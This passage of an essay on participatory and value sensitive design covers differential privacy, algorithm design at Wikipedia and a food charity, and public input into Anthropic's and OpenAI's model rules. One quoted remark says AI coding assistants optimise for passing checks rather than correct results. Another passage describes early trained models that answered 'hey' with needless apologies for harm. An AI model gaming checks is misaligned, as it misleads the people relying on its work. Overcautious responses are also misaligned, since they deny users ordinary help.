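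Article 25 also places the duty on organisations that control data, not directly on companies that only make software. The firm that sells a calendar showing full details by default may have no duty under this article, while each office that installs it has to find and change the setting.

### Differential privacy

In 2006 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined privacy strictly enough to prove things about it. Under their definition, called differential privacy, an analysis must produce any given result with nearly the same probability whether or not any one person's data are included. Nobody can then learn much about that person from the result.

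A procedure M satisfies the definition if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0, the two probabilities must be equal, so the result reveals nothing about anyone and is useless. As ε grows, the results can become more accurate but also reveal more about people.

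Randomised response, a survey technique that the economist Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, is a simple example of this. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 200 employees have put a false description in the shared calendar to hide a private appointment. Each employee flips a coin in secret. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

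An employee who has done it says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. One who hasn't says "yes" only if she gets tails and then heads, which has probability 1/4. The first probability is three times the second, and for "no" the ratio is reversed. So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.10.

If 70 people say "yes", the company can expect about 50 of those answers to come from the second coin. The other 20 come from the half of the staff who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 40 employees have hidden an appointment. The coins typically throw this estimate off by about 12 people. In a company of 20,000 with the same proportions, the estimate would be 4,000 and the typical error about 122, a much smaller share of the estimate. For the 20 field technicians alone, the error would be too large for the estimate to be useful.

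A single reply still reveals something. If a manager thought there was a 20% chance that an employee had hidden an appointment, a "yes" should raise his estimate to 43%. But she can always say that the coin determined her answer, and the limit on what her reply reveals holds whatever else the manager knows about her. This is stronger protection than removing names from a database, because people can often work out who is who from the remaining details.

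### What the formula leaves out

Differential privacy is closest to the idea of privacy as secrecy, but it protects even secrecy less with each repeated question. If the company asks the same question ten times, with new coin flips each time, the epsilons add up to about 11, and the factor of 3 becomes 3^10, or 59,049. Someone therefore has to choose a total limit, which cannot be derived from the mathematics. For the 2020 census data that states use to redraw electoral districts, the US Census Bureau chose a total ε of 19.61, under a slightly relaxed version of the definition. This is a worst-case limit, and a real attacker might learn far less, but someone told only that the census used differential privacy cannot tell how strong the protection was.

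The definition also allows conclusions about groups. If the survey shows that most employees hide appointments, the managers may start checking everyone's calendars, including those of people who refused to answer. No single person's data caused this, so the survey still meets the definition.

People who understand privacy as control would ask whether the staff agreed to the survey, while those who understand it as contextual integrity would ask whether an employer should have such information at all. A company could satisfy the formula even if the staff had not agreed and the employer should not have the information.

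Checking a claim of differential privacy also takes expertise. A tester can measure a web page's contrast in seconds, but a single published statistic looks the same with or without differential privacy. Someone has to prove that the procedure that produced it satisfies the definition, then check the code for mistakes. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidelines for evaluating such claims.

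### What made the difference

Web accessibility became a standard partly because it had a narrow definition, a test, a party liable for failure, and an organised group that wanted it enforced. The two versions of privacy each lack some of these.

| Condition | Web accessibility | Article 25 of the GDPR | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | Separate criteria, some with exact numbers | Mostly broad, apart from defaults | One formula |
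| Test | Software and human testers | Case-by-case judgement | Mathematical proof and inspection of the code |
| Liable party | Public bodies and many companies | Whoever controls the data | Usually nobody |
| Organised constituency | Disability organisations | Privacy groups | Mainly researchers |

Three cases cannot prove that a value needs all four conditions. Apple, Google and the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy without a law that named it, so a good definition can gain some adoption on its own. Meeting all four conditions also doesn't guarantee compliance, as WebAIM's figures show. But even a regulator that can impose large fines has to argue each case from the beginning if there is no test. If no one is liable, a company can publish an impressive ε for one product and ignore the definition in the next.

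The constituency may be harder to create for privacy than for access. A blind customer knows at once that she can't use the checkout, but someone whose employer or phone company misuses her data may never find out, so she has no reason to join a campaign.

Making these values precise also left parts of them out. W3C could define sufficient contrast, but it has no comparable number for whether people find a website's contents where they expect them. Differential privacy can limit what a survey reveals about one employee, but it does not settle whether the company should run the survey. The danger is that people treat the testable part as the whole value. McSaveney quotes Andrew Chung of Level Access, a company that sells accessibility testing, who says that AI coding assistants "optimize for a passing check, not a correct experience". Human developers working to a deadline are tempted to do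 the same.

The founders of value sensitive design listed universal usability and privacy among its values. Their conceptual investigations can produce narrow definitions, and they did this well for informed consent. But the contrast ratio came from research on vision, differential privacy from theoretical computer science, and Article 25 from privacy regulators and legislators. Liability came from courts and parliaments, which neither design tradition controls. Under IEEE 7000, companies are asked to write testable requirements but set their own thresholds, so two products can both pass while protecting people to very different degrees.

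The Scandinavian unions came closest to having all four. A data agreement gave a named employer duties that the union's stewards could check. However, these duties covered how a company introduced technology, not what the technology had to be like. Disabled people's organisations won standards for the product itself, but a website can meet every WCAG criterion even if its owner has never consulted a disabled person.

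## What happens when the methods are applied to machine learning?

Designers have applied both traditions to machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules that programmers write. On Wikipedia, volunteers helped shape a tool for recruiting newcomers. In Pittsburgh, people connected to a food charity trained models that voted on where donations should go. Participants in both projects changed what the software did, but surveys of the wider field suggest that people rarely take part in building the model itself, and it is often hard to tell how much they could decide.

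### What changes when behaviour is learned

Suppose the company adds an assistant to its shared calendar that decides whose appointment to move when two meetings clash. With ordinary software, a programmer would write a rule, such as "move the smaller meeting", and an employee who disliked it could ask for a different one. With machine learning, developers would choose what the model should predict, perhaps who will agree to reschedule, and train it on years of calendar records. If secretaries have usually rescheduled for managers, the model will tend to move the secretaries' appointments. But no line of the program contains that rule, so there is no specific feature for a secretary to object to or a programmer to delete.

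In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) describe how such models are usually built. Developers define what the model should predict, train it on past data and apply it to new cases. A single target rarely captures everything that matters, and a model trained on past decisions may repeat the mistakes in them.

Developers also make these choices before users have anything to try. The typographers in the UTOPIA project could judge a cardboard mock-up by laying out a page on it. But a secretary who tried a mock-up of the calendar assistant would see only a few suggested times. She would need to see hundreds of suggestions to different people to notice that the assistant favoured managers.

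The system can also change after release, because developers retrain models on new data. A requirement such as "colleagues see only whether a person is free" remains met until somebody changes the program. A comparable requirement for the assistant would be statistical. For example, over 1,000 clashes, it might have to move secretaries' appointments no more often than managers'. Someone would have to check this again after every retraining.

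Wikipedia's experience shows that a tool can meet its target and still do harm. Its editors use automatic tools to detect and undo bad edits. Zhu and colleagues note that the tools do this efficiently, but that well-meaning newcomers left in large numbers when the tools undid their edits. This went against a community policy, "don't bite newcomers", and hindered Wikipedia's growth.

### Recruiting newcomers on Wikipedia

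A WikiProject is a group of volunteers who work together on Wikipedia's coverage of a subject, such as medicine or military history. New editors can find help and protection there, but the groups were in decline. Their number had peaked at about 2,157, and by July 2017 only 506 were active. Zhu and colleagues built a tool to help them find new members, using a method they call value-sensitive algorithm design:

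1. Identify the stakeholders and find out what they value.
2. Choose algorithms that fit those values and build prototypes.
3. Agree on acceptable ways of working with the community.
4. Release the algorithms, collect feedback and refine them.
5. Evaluate whether people accept the algorithms, how accurate they are and how they affect the community.

The researchers identified three groups of stakeholders: newcomers, the WikiProjects' organisers and the Wikipedia community as a whole. They posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 WikiProjects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. They relied on earlier research for the views of newcomers and the wider community. The people the tool would rank therefore had no direct say at the start, although some later commented on the invitations they received.

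The replies revealed a conflict over whom to recruit. Organisers tended to prefer editors with some experience, while Wikipedia as a whole badly needed to keep inexperienced ones. The researchers included both inexperienced editors (5 to 99 edits) and experienced ones (100 to 999), and ranked the two groups separately so that experienced editors would not fill the top of every list.

Earlier research had found that newcomers did well in a WikiProject if they shared its interests or already knew its members, but some organisers cared only about shared interests when judging who would fit in. The researchers built algorithms for both criteria and tried them side by side.

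They could also have sent the invitations automatically, but organisers wanted to choose whom to invite. One objected to a system that would "coldly spam invites by algorithm". The researchers ruled out full automation, following the same logic as value dams. Organisers received a table of about 12 suggested newcomers at a time, with the reason for each suggestion.

### The six-month trial

The researchers acted on organisers' complaints about the suggestions. After the first of four batches, organisers pointed out that some suggested newcomers had been vandalising articles, so the researchers began to screen out anyone with a block, ban or warning. They also rewrote explanations that organisers had found unhelpful.

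In all, 16 organisers from 18 WikiProjects actively used the tool. They received 385 suggestions, rated 229 of them and sent 100 invitations. The algorithms did not do equally well:

| Algorithm | How it ranks newcomers | Average rating (1 to 5) | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rule-based | Counts recent edits to the project's articles | 3.24 | 47% |
| Co-edit | Compares the articles they edited with those that members edited | 2.76 | 28% |
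| Category-based | Compares the broad topics they edit with the project's topics | 2.36 | 16% |
| Bonds-based | Counts their messages to current members | 2.33 | 22% |

The simplest algorithm clearly got the best ratings, but the ratings measure what organisers thought of the newcomers, not how they would have turned out. The bonds-based algorithm did poorly even though earlier research had found that social ties predict success in a WikiProject. The researchers left the final choice to organisers, which also let organisers settle the disagreement about fit.

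Organisers invited 34% of the experienced newcomers they rated and 32% of the inexperienced ones. The similar rates are surprising, since many organisers had told the researchers they preferred experience. Separate rankings probably helped the inexperienced newcomers, because every organiser saw some promising ones.

Experienced newcomers invited by organisers became significantly more active in the WikiProjects than a comparison group. In their main findings, Zhu and colleagues report no such gain for inexperienced newcomers, whom Wikipedia was struggling to keep. Organisers also chose whom to invite, so they may have picked people who would have become more active anyway.

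The researchers had good reason to listen, because Wikipedia's editors had fought its parent foundation in 2014 over a new image viewer, and in 2017 they adopted a policy under which disruptive researchers could lose their editing privileges. The researchers published their plans early and let organisers opt in. A company's employees rarely have this kind of power over the people who design the software they use.

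The project is also weaker evidence about machine learning than its name suggests, because its algorithms learn very little from data. They mostly count or compare edits, and none was trained on organisers' past decisions. This let the researchers avoid much of the difficulty of learned behaviour. If an organiser asked why someone was on the list, the researchers could answer, "She edited five of your articles last month."

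*Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) applies the method to a machine learning system that predicts the quality of Wikipedia edits, and reports interviews about what stakeholders value. *We Need a Woman in Music* (2022) likewise uses the first step to study which articles Wikipedia should prioritize. These studies show that other researchers can follow the first step, but provide little evidence that the later, more demanding steps are as easy to repeat. In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (2018), a GroupLens blog post about the Wikipedia project, the researchers admit that they may "offer more questions than answers" on some of the method's challenges.

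### Models that vote on food deliveries

In the Wikipedia project, the researchers interpreted people's opinions and made most of the trade-offs themselves. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to give that job to the people affected. Lee's team worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its staff choose an organisation, such as a food pantry, to receive each donation, and a volunteer drives it there.

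On a busy day, each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save the dispatchers time and distribute the food more fairly. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so getting food to the recipients who need it most means longer drives.

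Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. The method worked like this:

1. A participant saw two possible recipients for a donation, which differed in factors such as distance, local poverty rate and time since their last delivery. She chose one, then did the same for many other pairs.
2. The researchers used machine learning to find the weights that best fitted her choices.
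3. If she wanted, she could also write her own rule by giving each factor a score. If this changed her mind, she could answer new comparisons to retrain the first model.
4. She looked at decisions made by both models and chose the one that represented her better.
5. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings into a recommendation for the dispatcher.

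Each participant's learned model scores a recipient as β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where the x's are the factors and the β's are the participant's weights. The researchers allow for some randomness in the answers, because people don't always choose consistently.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A load of bread could go to pantry A, which is 2 miles away in an area with 10% poverty, to B, 6 miles away with 30% poverty, or to C, 13 miles away with 50% poverty. A volunteer who prefers A to B is unwilling to drive four extra miles to reach an area with 20 percentage points more poverty. For her, then, each mile outweighs more than five points of poverty. Further comparisons narrow this down to six. The score is the poverty rate minus her weight multiplied by the distance, so A gets 10 − (6 × 2) = −2. The same calculation for three participants gives:

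| Participant | Weight per mile | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Volunteer | 6 | −2 | −6 | −28 | A, B, C |
| Pantry director | 2 | 6 | 18 | 24 | C, B, A |
| Staff member | 4 | 2 | 6 | −2 | B, A, C |

The system combines the rankings with a Borda count. With three options, first place is worth two points, second place one and last place none. A gets 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 points, B gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and C gets 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, so the bread goes to B. Counting only first choices would have produced a three-way tie, but B wins the Borda count because nobody ranks it last.

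The result depends on who takes part. If two more volunteers with the same priorities joined and every vote counted equally, A would win by 7 points to 6.

### Who voted, and what came of it

The people who ate the food had no models of their own, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually knew nothing about how the food reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. All the participants were white except one, who was Asian, and only 15 of the 23 completed all the individual sessions.

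The researchers also chose the factors before anyone voted. They took them from an earlier study of what the charity's stakeholders considered fair, but kept only those that people often mentioned and that had reliable data. A participant could give poverty a high weight but could not add a factor that nobody had measured.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the combined algorithm and considered it fair. In a test on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. Lee and colleagues caution that the way people built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed.

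A test on past donations can measure how far each delivery would have travelled, but not whether a volunteer would have agreed to drive it. It is unclear whether the charity later used the algorithm for its daily deliveries. So there is good evidence that people without technical training can build models they recognise as their own, but not that those models gave them lasting influence over where the food went.

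Once the models were in regular use, a volunteer's model would keep voting on her behalf even after she changed her mind or left the charity. She would need a way to retrain or withdraw it.

### Who takes part in AI projects

Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined 37 AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed five researchers about how they found participants. Many projects involved more than one kind of participant:

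| Participants | Projects (of 37) |
|---|---:|
| People who use the system to make decisions | 24 |
| People who create or label data | 23 |
| Collaborators | 17 |
| People about whom the system makes decisions | 14 |
| Clients | 9 |
| Regulators and governing bodies | 6 |

A system's users and the people who supply its data take part in its design more often than the people it makes decisions about. One team built a tool for healthcare workers without recruiting patients, much as earlier designers of medical records had overlooked patients.

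Researchers started recruitment in 24 of the 37 projects, and participants did in only five. Researchers most often recruited through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups, which makes people easier to reach but leaves out those who don't belong to one. Only 17 projects had documentation of how every group was recruited. Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which 70% of the AI practitioners interviewed said their samples were not inclusive.

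Practitioners in companies also have trouble involving people. In studies by Fernando Delgado, Lara Groves and their respective colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, practitioners said they needed clearer guidance and better incentives to do so. One academic who had left a group out of a study told Kim and colleagues that including that group might have added years to the work.

### At which stage, and with how much power

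Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, mapped 131 participatory AI projects and recorded the stages at which people took part. Many projects involved them at several:

| Stage | Projects (of 131) |
|---|---:|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Kim and colleagues found a different pattern in their smaller collection. People took part in defining the problem in only eight projects, in developing the dataset in 10, and in deployment and monitoring in 11. Another 11 projects involved people at every stage. The patterns probably differ because Mushkani deliberately added governance projects, such as public registers of algorithms. But both collections had little participation in building the model, and Kim and colleagues counted only five projects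 at that stage, apart from the 11 that covered every stage.

This gap matters because developers settle many trade-offs while they build the model. In the calendar example, staff might help define the problem as "fewer clashes" and later evaluate whether the assistant is useful. But if developers alone decide that the model should predict who will give way, the staff may never learn why secretaries keep losing their appointments.

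Kim and colleagues used a scale from Delgado and colleagues to describe how much power participants had. Its four levels are consulting people, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the project. Kim and colleagues list nine projects at "consult", 16 at "include", 11 at "collaborate" and 10 at "own", with some projects at more than one level. They list the Wikipedia tool at "include" and WeBuildAI at "collaborate".

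These levels are hard to assign. One project, which built tools for workers to audit the software managing them, is listed at three levels and also among the projects that were difficult to classify. It may well have given different people different amounts of power, which a single label for the whole project would not show.

Mushkani's figures look more encouraging. He classifies 39 projects as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance, but only six as public consultation. However, he included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions and excluded those that merely tested a product on users, so the map cannot show how common participation without influence is. The United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the 131 projects, partly because the searches relied mainly on English- and German-language sources.

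Participants' influence also ends if nobody maintains the system. Three of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that algorithms they had built for nonprofits were no longer in use. Some researchers had moved to other universities, and in other cases the nonprofit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. Five interviews are too few to show how often this happens. The loss of researchers and funding resembles what ended participation in the older workplace projects, but changes in data collection are an additional risk.

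### The charge of participation-washing

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and her colleagues criticised "participation-washing" in AI. In Kim and colleagues' summary, developers can use participatory methods to benefit themselves at participants' expense and to manufacture consent for decisions they made undemocratically. In *Power to the People?*, published the same year, Abeba Birhane and her colleagues raised the related concern that communities will supply data or lend a project legitimacy while getting little influence or benefit in return.

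Sloane and her colleagues distinguish participation as labour from participation as consultation. A count of projects can easily obscure this difference. Kim and colleagues' 37 projects include ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to train image recognition systems. The people who labelled the pictures did a great deal of work, but it gave them no say over what others later built with the collection.

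Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Co-Producing AI* that most participation in AI is still brief or confined to one phase. Experts usually keep control of the problem definition, the deployment and what happens afterwards. The paper nevertheless cites evidence from logistics, agriculture and medicine that involving frontline users can make a system work better and reveal risks that developers miss.

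The Wikipedia trial supports this defence, because organisers noticed that the tool was recommending vandals. Leaving people out can also make a project fail. Lee and colleagues describe software for setting school start times in Boston. Its developers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the community, and the city dropped the software after protests.

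Consultation can therefore make a system better, and an organisation that cannot share control may still have good reason to consult. But this does not answer the criticism about power. People in Boston stopped the software through public opposition, not by taking part in its design. In the calendar example, secretaries might help developers predict more accurately which appointments they will give up. The assistant would then work better for the managers, but the secretaries would have no more control over it.

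Even participants' satisfaction is ambiguous evidence. The people who built models for 412 Food Rescue became more sympathetic to the charity. They may have learned how difficult its decisions were, which would be a benefit. But a company that wanted to reduce criticism would want the same result.

### How to recognise influence

Mushkani proposes that any project claiming to be participatory should record, at minimum, the stage at which people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced and how their input became a decision. He treats a project without this information as insufficiently documented. Outsiders cannot use the record to confirm that participation was good, but they can check the specific claims in it.

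The Wikipedia project comes close to meeting this standard. The researchers ruled out automatic invitations after organisers objected to them, and added a filter after organisers complained about vandals. A better record would also include the requests the researchers refused, and why. If a company accepts every suggestion about explanations but rejects every suggestion about what the system is for, a list of only the accepted changes will exaggerate the participants' power.

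With WeBuildAI's method, researchers could measure a group's influence by removing its members' models, recounting the votes and checking how often the recommendation changes. If it almost never changed, the group would have little influence. In the bread example, A and B would tie at three points each without the pantry director's model, so her vote makes B win. Researchers would also need to record how often dispatchers ignored the recommendation, since the votes have little effect if staff routinely override the result.

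This test covers only the decisions that participants can vote on. The recipients' staff could change how much weight poverty received, but the recount would not show whether they could have added a factor, let the people who ate the food take part or rejected the algorithm. For the calendar assistant, the company would also have to show whether staff could change the prediction target, see test results after each retraining and switch the assistant off if it kept moving the secretaries' appointments.

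## Can the public shape a general-purpose AI model?

Members of the public have influenced the rules AI companies write for their models, but the companies decide which suggestions to accept. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, compared its rules with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries and changed some of the rules. A researcher in Montreal has since proposed a ledger that would record what each contribution changed and let communities pause a system.

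### Why a general-purpose model is harder

The UTOPIA researchers designed newspaper tools with members of one trade, who could try them in a laboratory. A general-purpose model drafts letters, explains medical results and writes software for hundreds of millions of people. A value sensitive designer who listed its direct and indirect stakeholders would have to include almost everyone, because even someone who never opens a chatbot may receive a rejection letter written by one. A participatory designer would find no shared workplace or union through which the users could call a meeting, elect a steward or go on strike.

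One company also controls the basic rules. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a chain of command. The model's developer sets rules that nobody else can override. A business that builds a product on the model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually cannot see. Users' requests have the lowest priority.

Suppose the assistant in the shared office calendar runs on a general-purpose model. The staff can still bargain with their employer over the assistant's system prompt, and a data agreement could forbid the employer from telling the assistant to report on individual employees. But the staff have no contract with the model's developer, which can change the model without asking them or their employer.

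A company can make such changes quickly because it can edit a system prompt without retraining the model. On 9 July 2025, xAI deleted an instruction for its Grok chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Three days later it added a similar one. If the public helped write a model's principles, a company could undo part of that work just as quickly.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

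Anthropic trains its models with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. Its employees had compiled Claude's constitution themselves, partly from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For the experiment, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that looks for ways to give the public a say in AI development.

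*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), participants also had to have discussed generative AI in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilot tests without this filter, people were confused and submitted off-topic statements.

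Huang and colleagues did not expect the filter to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the filter required people to have discussed the subject in the past month, which is stricter than having heard of ChatGPT. It probably excluded many people who will first encounter a model when an employer or a government office uses one to deal with them.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, which doesn't match its own totals.)

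CIP then removed duplicate, hateful, nonsensical or irrelevant statements, which left 275. A typical participant had voted on only a small part of this list, and nobody voted on the finished constitution.

### How votes became principles

The researchers could have kept every statement that a majority supported. Instead, they used a measure called group-aware consensus, which gives more protection to minorities. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Before the researchers cleaned the data, the groups had 708 and 386 members. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of the other:

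score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose 86% of each group agrees with a statement. Its score is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If 99% of the larger group and 62% of the smaller one agree with another statement, about 86% of all participants still agree with it, but its score is only 0.99 × 0.62 = 0.61. The researchers' cutoff was about 0.72, so only the first statement would pass.

Like value dams, this procedure lets a minority block something that most people want. But it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. If 5% of participants object to a statement and are spread evenly across both groups, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes easily, even if those 5% are the only people it would harm. The number of groups also affects the result. If the software had sorted participants into three groups, a statement with 86% support in each would have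 scored 0.64 and failed.

The researchers based the cutoff on the length of Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 separate ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They kept the lists similar because they didn't know whether the training would work with a very different one. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

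The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's concentrated on what to avoid.

The rejected statements included one that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and an opposing one that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups. The procedure captured what people already agreed on but left out this long-standing political disagreement.

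### Did the public's principles change the model?

The researchers trained two fairly small models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's. During training, each model wrote two responses to a prompt, a grader model picked the one that better fit a principle from its constitution, and the training rewarded responses like the chosen one. Everything except the constitution was the same for both models, so the researchers could attribute any difference in behaviour to the principles.

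| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo score) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people (Elo score) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The public's principles did not make the model less capable. Elo scores come from asking people which of two models gave the better answer. On the usual scale, a 22-point gap means raters would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution as the less harmful one about 53% of the time. The 2024 paper calls this difference "only just statistically significant", while Anthropic's 2023 announcement reported no significant difference.

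The clearest gain was on a test of social bias, which gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it relies on a stereotype. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the difference as small.

The public model's answers to American opinion surveys were less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants may have wanted it to do so. A voter may hold strong views on taxes and still not want a chatbot to give an opinion on them, so a survey of people's opinions is a poor guide to how they want a model to behave.

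None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate such constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows a particular principle. Many of the principles would be hard to test. "Choose the response that is most friendly", for example, doesn't define what counts as passing, which a good design requirement would do. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts. Anthropic later called this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

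### What the researchers decided

Anthropic published a long account of its own judgement calls, which makes it possible to compare the participants' decisions with the researchers':

| Stage | Participants | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the public | No part | Chose American adults familiar with AI |
| Setting the agenda | Proposed statements | Wrote the examples and removed unsuitable statements |
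| Selecting principles | Voted on some of the statements | Chose the formula and the cutoff |
| Writing the constitution | Supplied the original wording | Merged and reworded the statements |
| Training and testing | No part | Chose the prompts, the tests and the balance between harmless and helpful answers |
| Using the result | No part | Decided whether to put it into a product |

The agenda let participants discuss how the model should answer, but not who should be allowed to use it or for what. CIP removed a proposal to keep the AI away from people with criminal records, along with others about what the product could do. Many people would welcome the removal of that proposal, but the same rule would also exclude a demand that employers tell staff when a model is assessing them.

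The models also depended on how much weight training gave to harmlessness relative to helpfulness. Early versions answered the prompt "hey" by apologizing for their previous inappropriate and harmful responses, and the researchers fixed this by giving harmlessness less weight. Nobody outside the research team had a vote on this adjustment, which changed every answer. In WeBuildAI, by contrast, each participant had a model that voted on every food donation.

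When Anthropic published the results in October 2023, Claude still relied on the constitution written by its employees. In March 2024 the company reported adding a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The experiment therefore had some influence on a released product, but Anthropic chose which principle to take.

### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

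In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically which rules AI systems should follow. It said the results were not meant to be binding, at least for now. The grants paid for outside teams to test methods, so they gave the public no direct say over ChatGPT.

OpenAI later began gathering public views on its Model Spec, a document first published in 2024 that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and had been born in more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

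Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained the rankings. Participants did not read the Model Spec. The exercise was closer to trying a mock-up than to voting on abstract principles. Someone may agree that a chatbot should be "respectful" but discover what she means by that only when she compares four answers.

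OpenAI compared these preferences with its rules by having a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If it refers to pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from preferences the model had already learned from other people rather than from the written rules.

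### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A reasoning model looked for patterns and tested whether a new wording would bring the rankings closer together. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. But reading every response by hand would be impractical with many more participants.

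OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, the company clarified its rule on political content for broad audiences, declined to allow tailored political content, and postponed a change on erotica for adults.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling some preferences. A participant who likes a persuasive political message is judging one message, while the company has to consider what would happen if someone used its model to send millions, each adapted to its reader. But the participants never heard this argument, so they could not answer it or change their minds. OpenAI did not show them the final proposals either, and admits that it may have misinterpreted them.

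In the same post, OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to its higher-level rules. The public therefore had a better chance of changing default behaviour, which users and businesses can often adjust themselves, than of changing the rules that nobody outside the company can override.

### Is any of this binding?

Public input into the Model Spec is still advisory. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group from across the company approves the final version. Public feedback is one source of changes, along with internal problems, new policies and new products. OpenAI reports that it has made many changes in response to this feedback, but it has not given the public a vote on the final text or a way to appeal.

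Publishing the rules has some value, because users can point to a rule and complain that ChatGPT has broken it. OpenAI has also released tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Model Spec, and admits that its models do not yet follow it fully. In the 1970s, Norwegian stewards similarly gained the right to see the documents behind their employers' computer systems. But they also had the right to discuss a system before managers introduced it, under an agreement that managers could not rewrite alone.

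### A ledger of what participation changed

Rashid Mushkani's *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (February 2026) proposes a participation ledger to give participants more durable influence. The ledger is a digital record that would link each contribution to a change in an AI system and to a test of that change.

He gives the example of a city that uses an image generator to consult residents about a waterfront promenade:

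1. Residents notice that the pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records their complaint, along with how they will be paid and how others may reuse their contribution.
2. The developers change the system and link the change to the complaint.
3. They add a test with fixed prompts and a scoring guide that the residents helped to define. The current version passes.
4. A later version fails the same test, and the ledger records this.
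5. A community steward issues a "capability voucher", which pauses the image generator in the consultation until the developers have fixed it and it passes again.
6. The residents who contributed the test receive credit, which the organisation can convert into payment.

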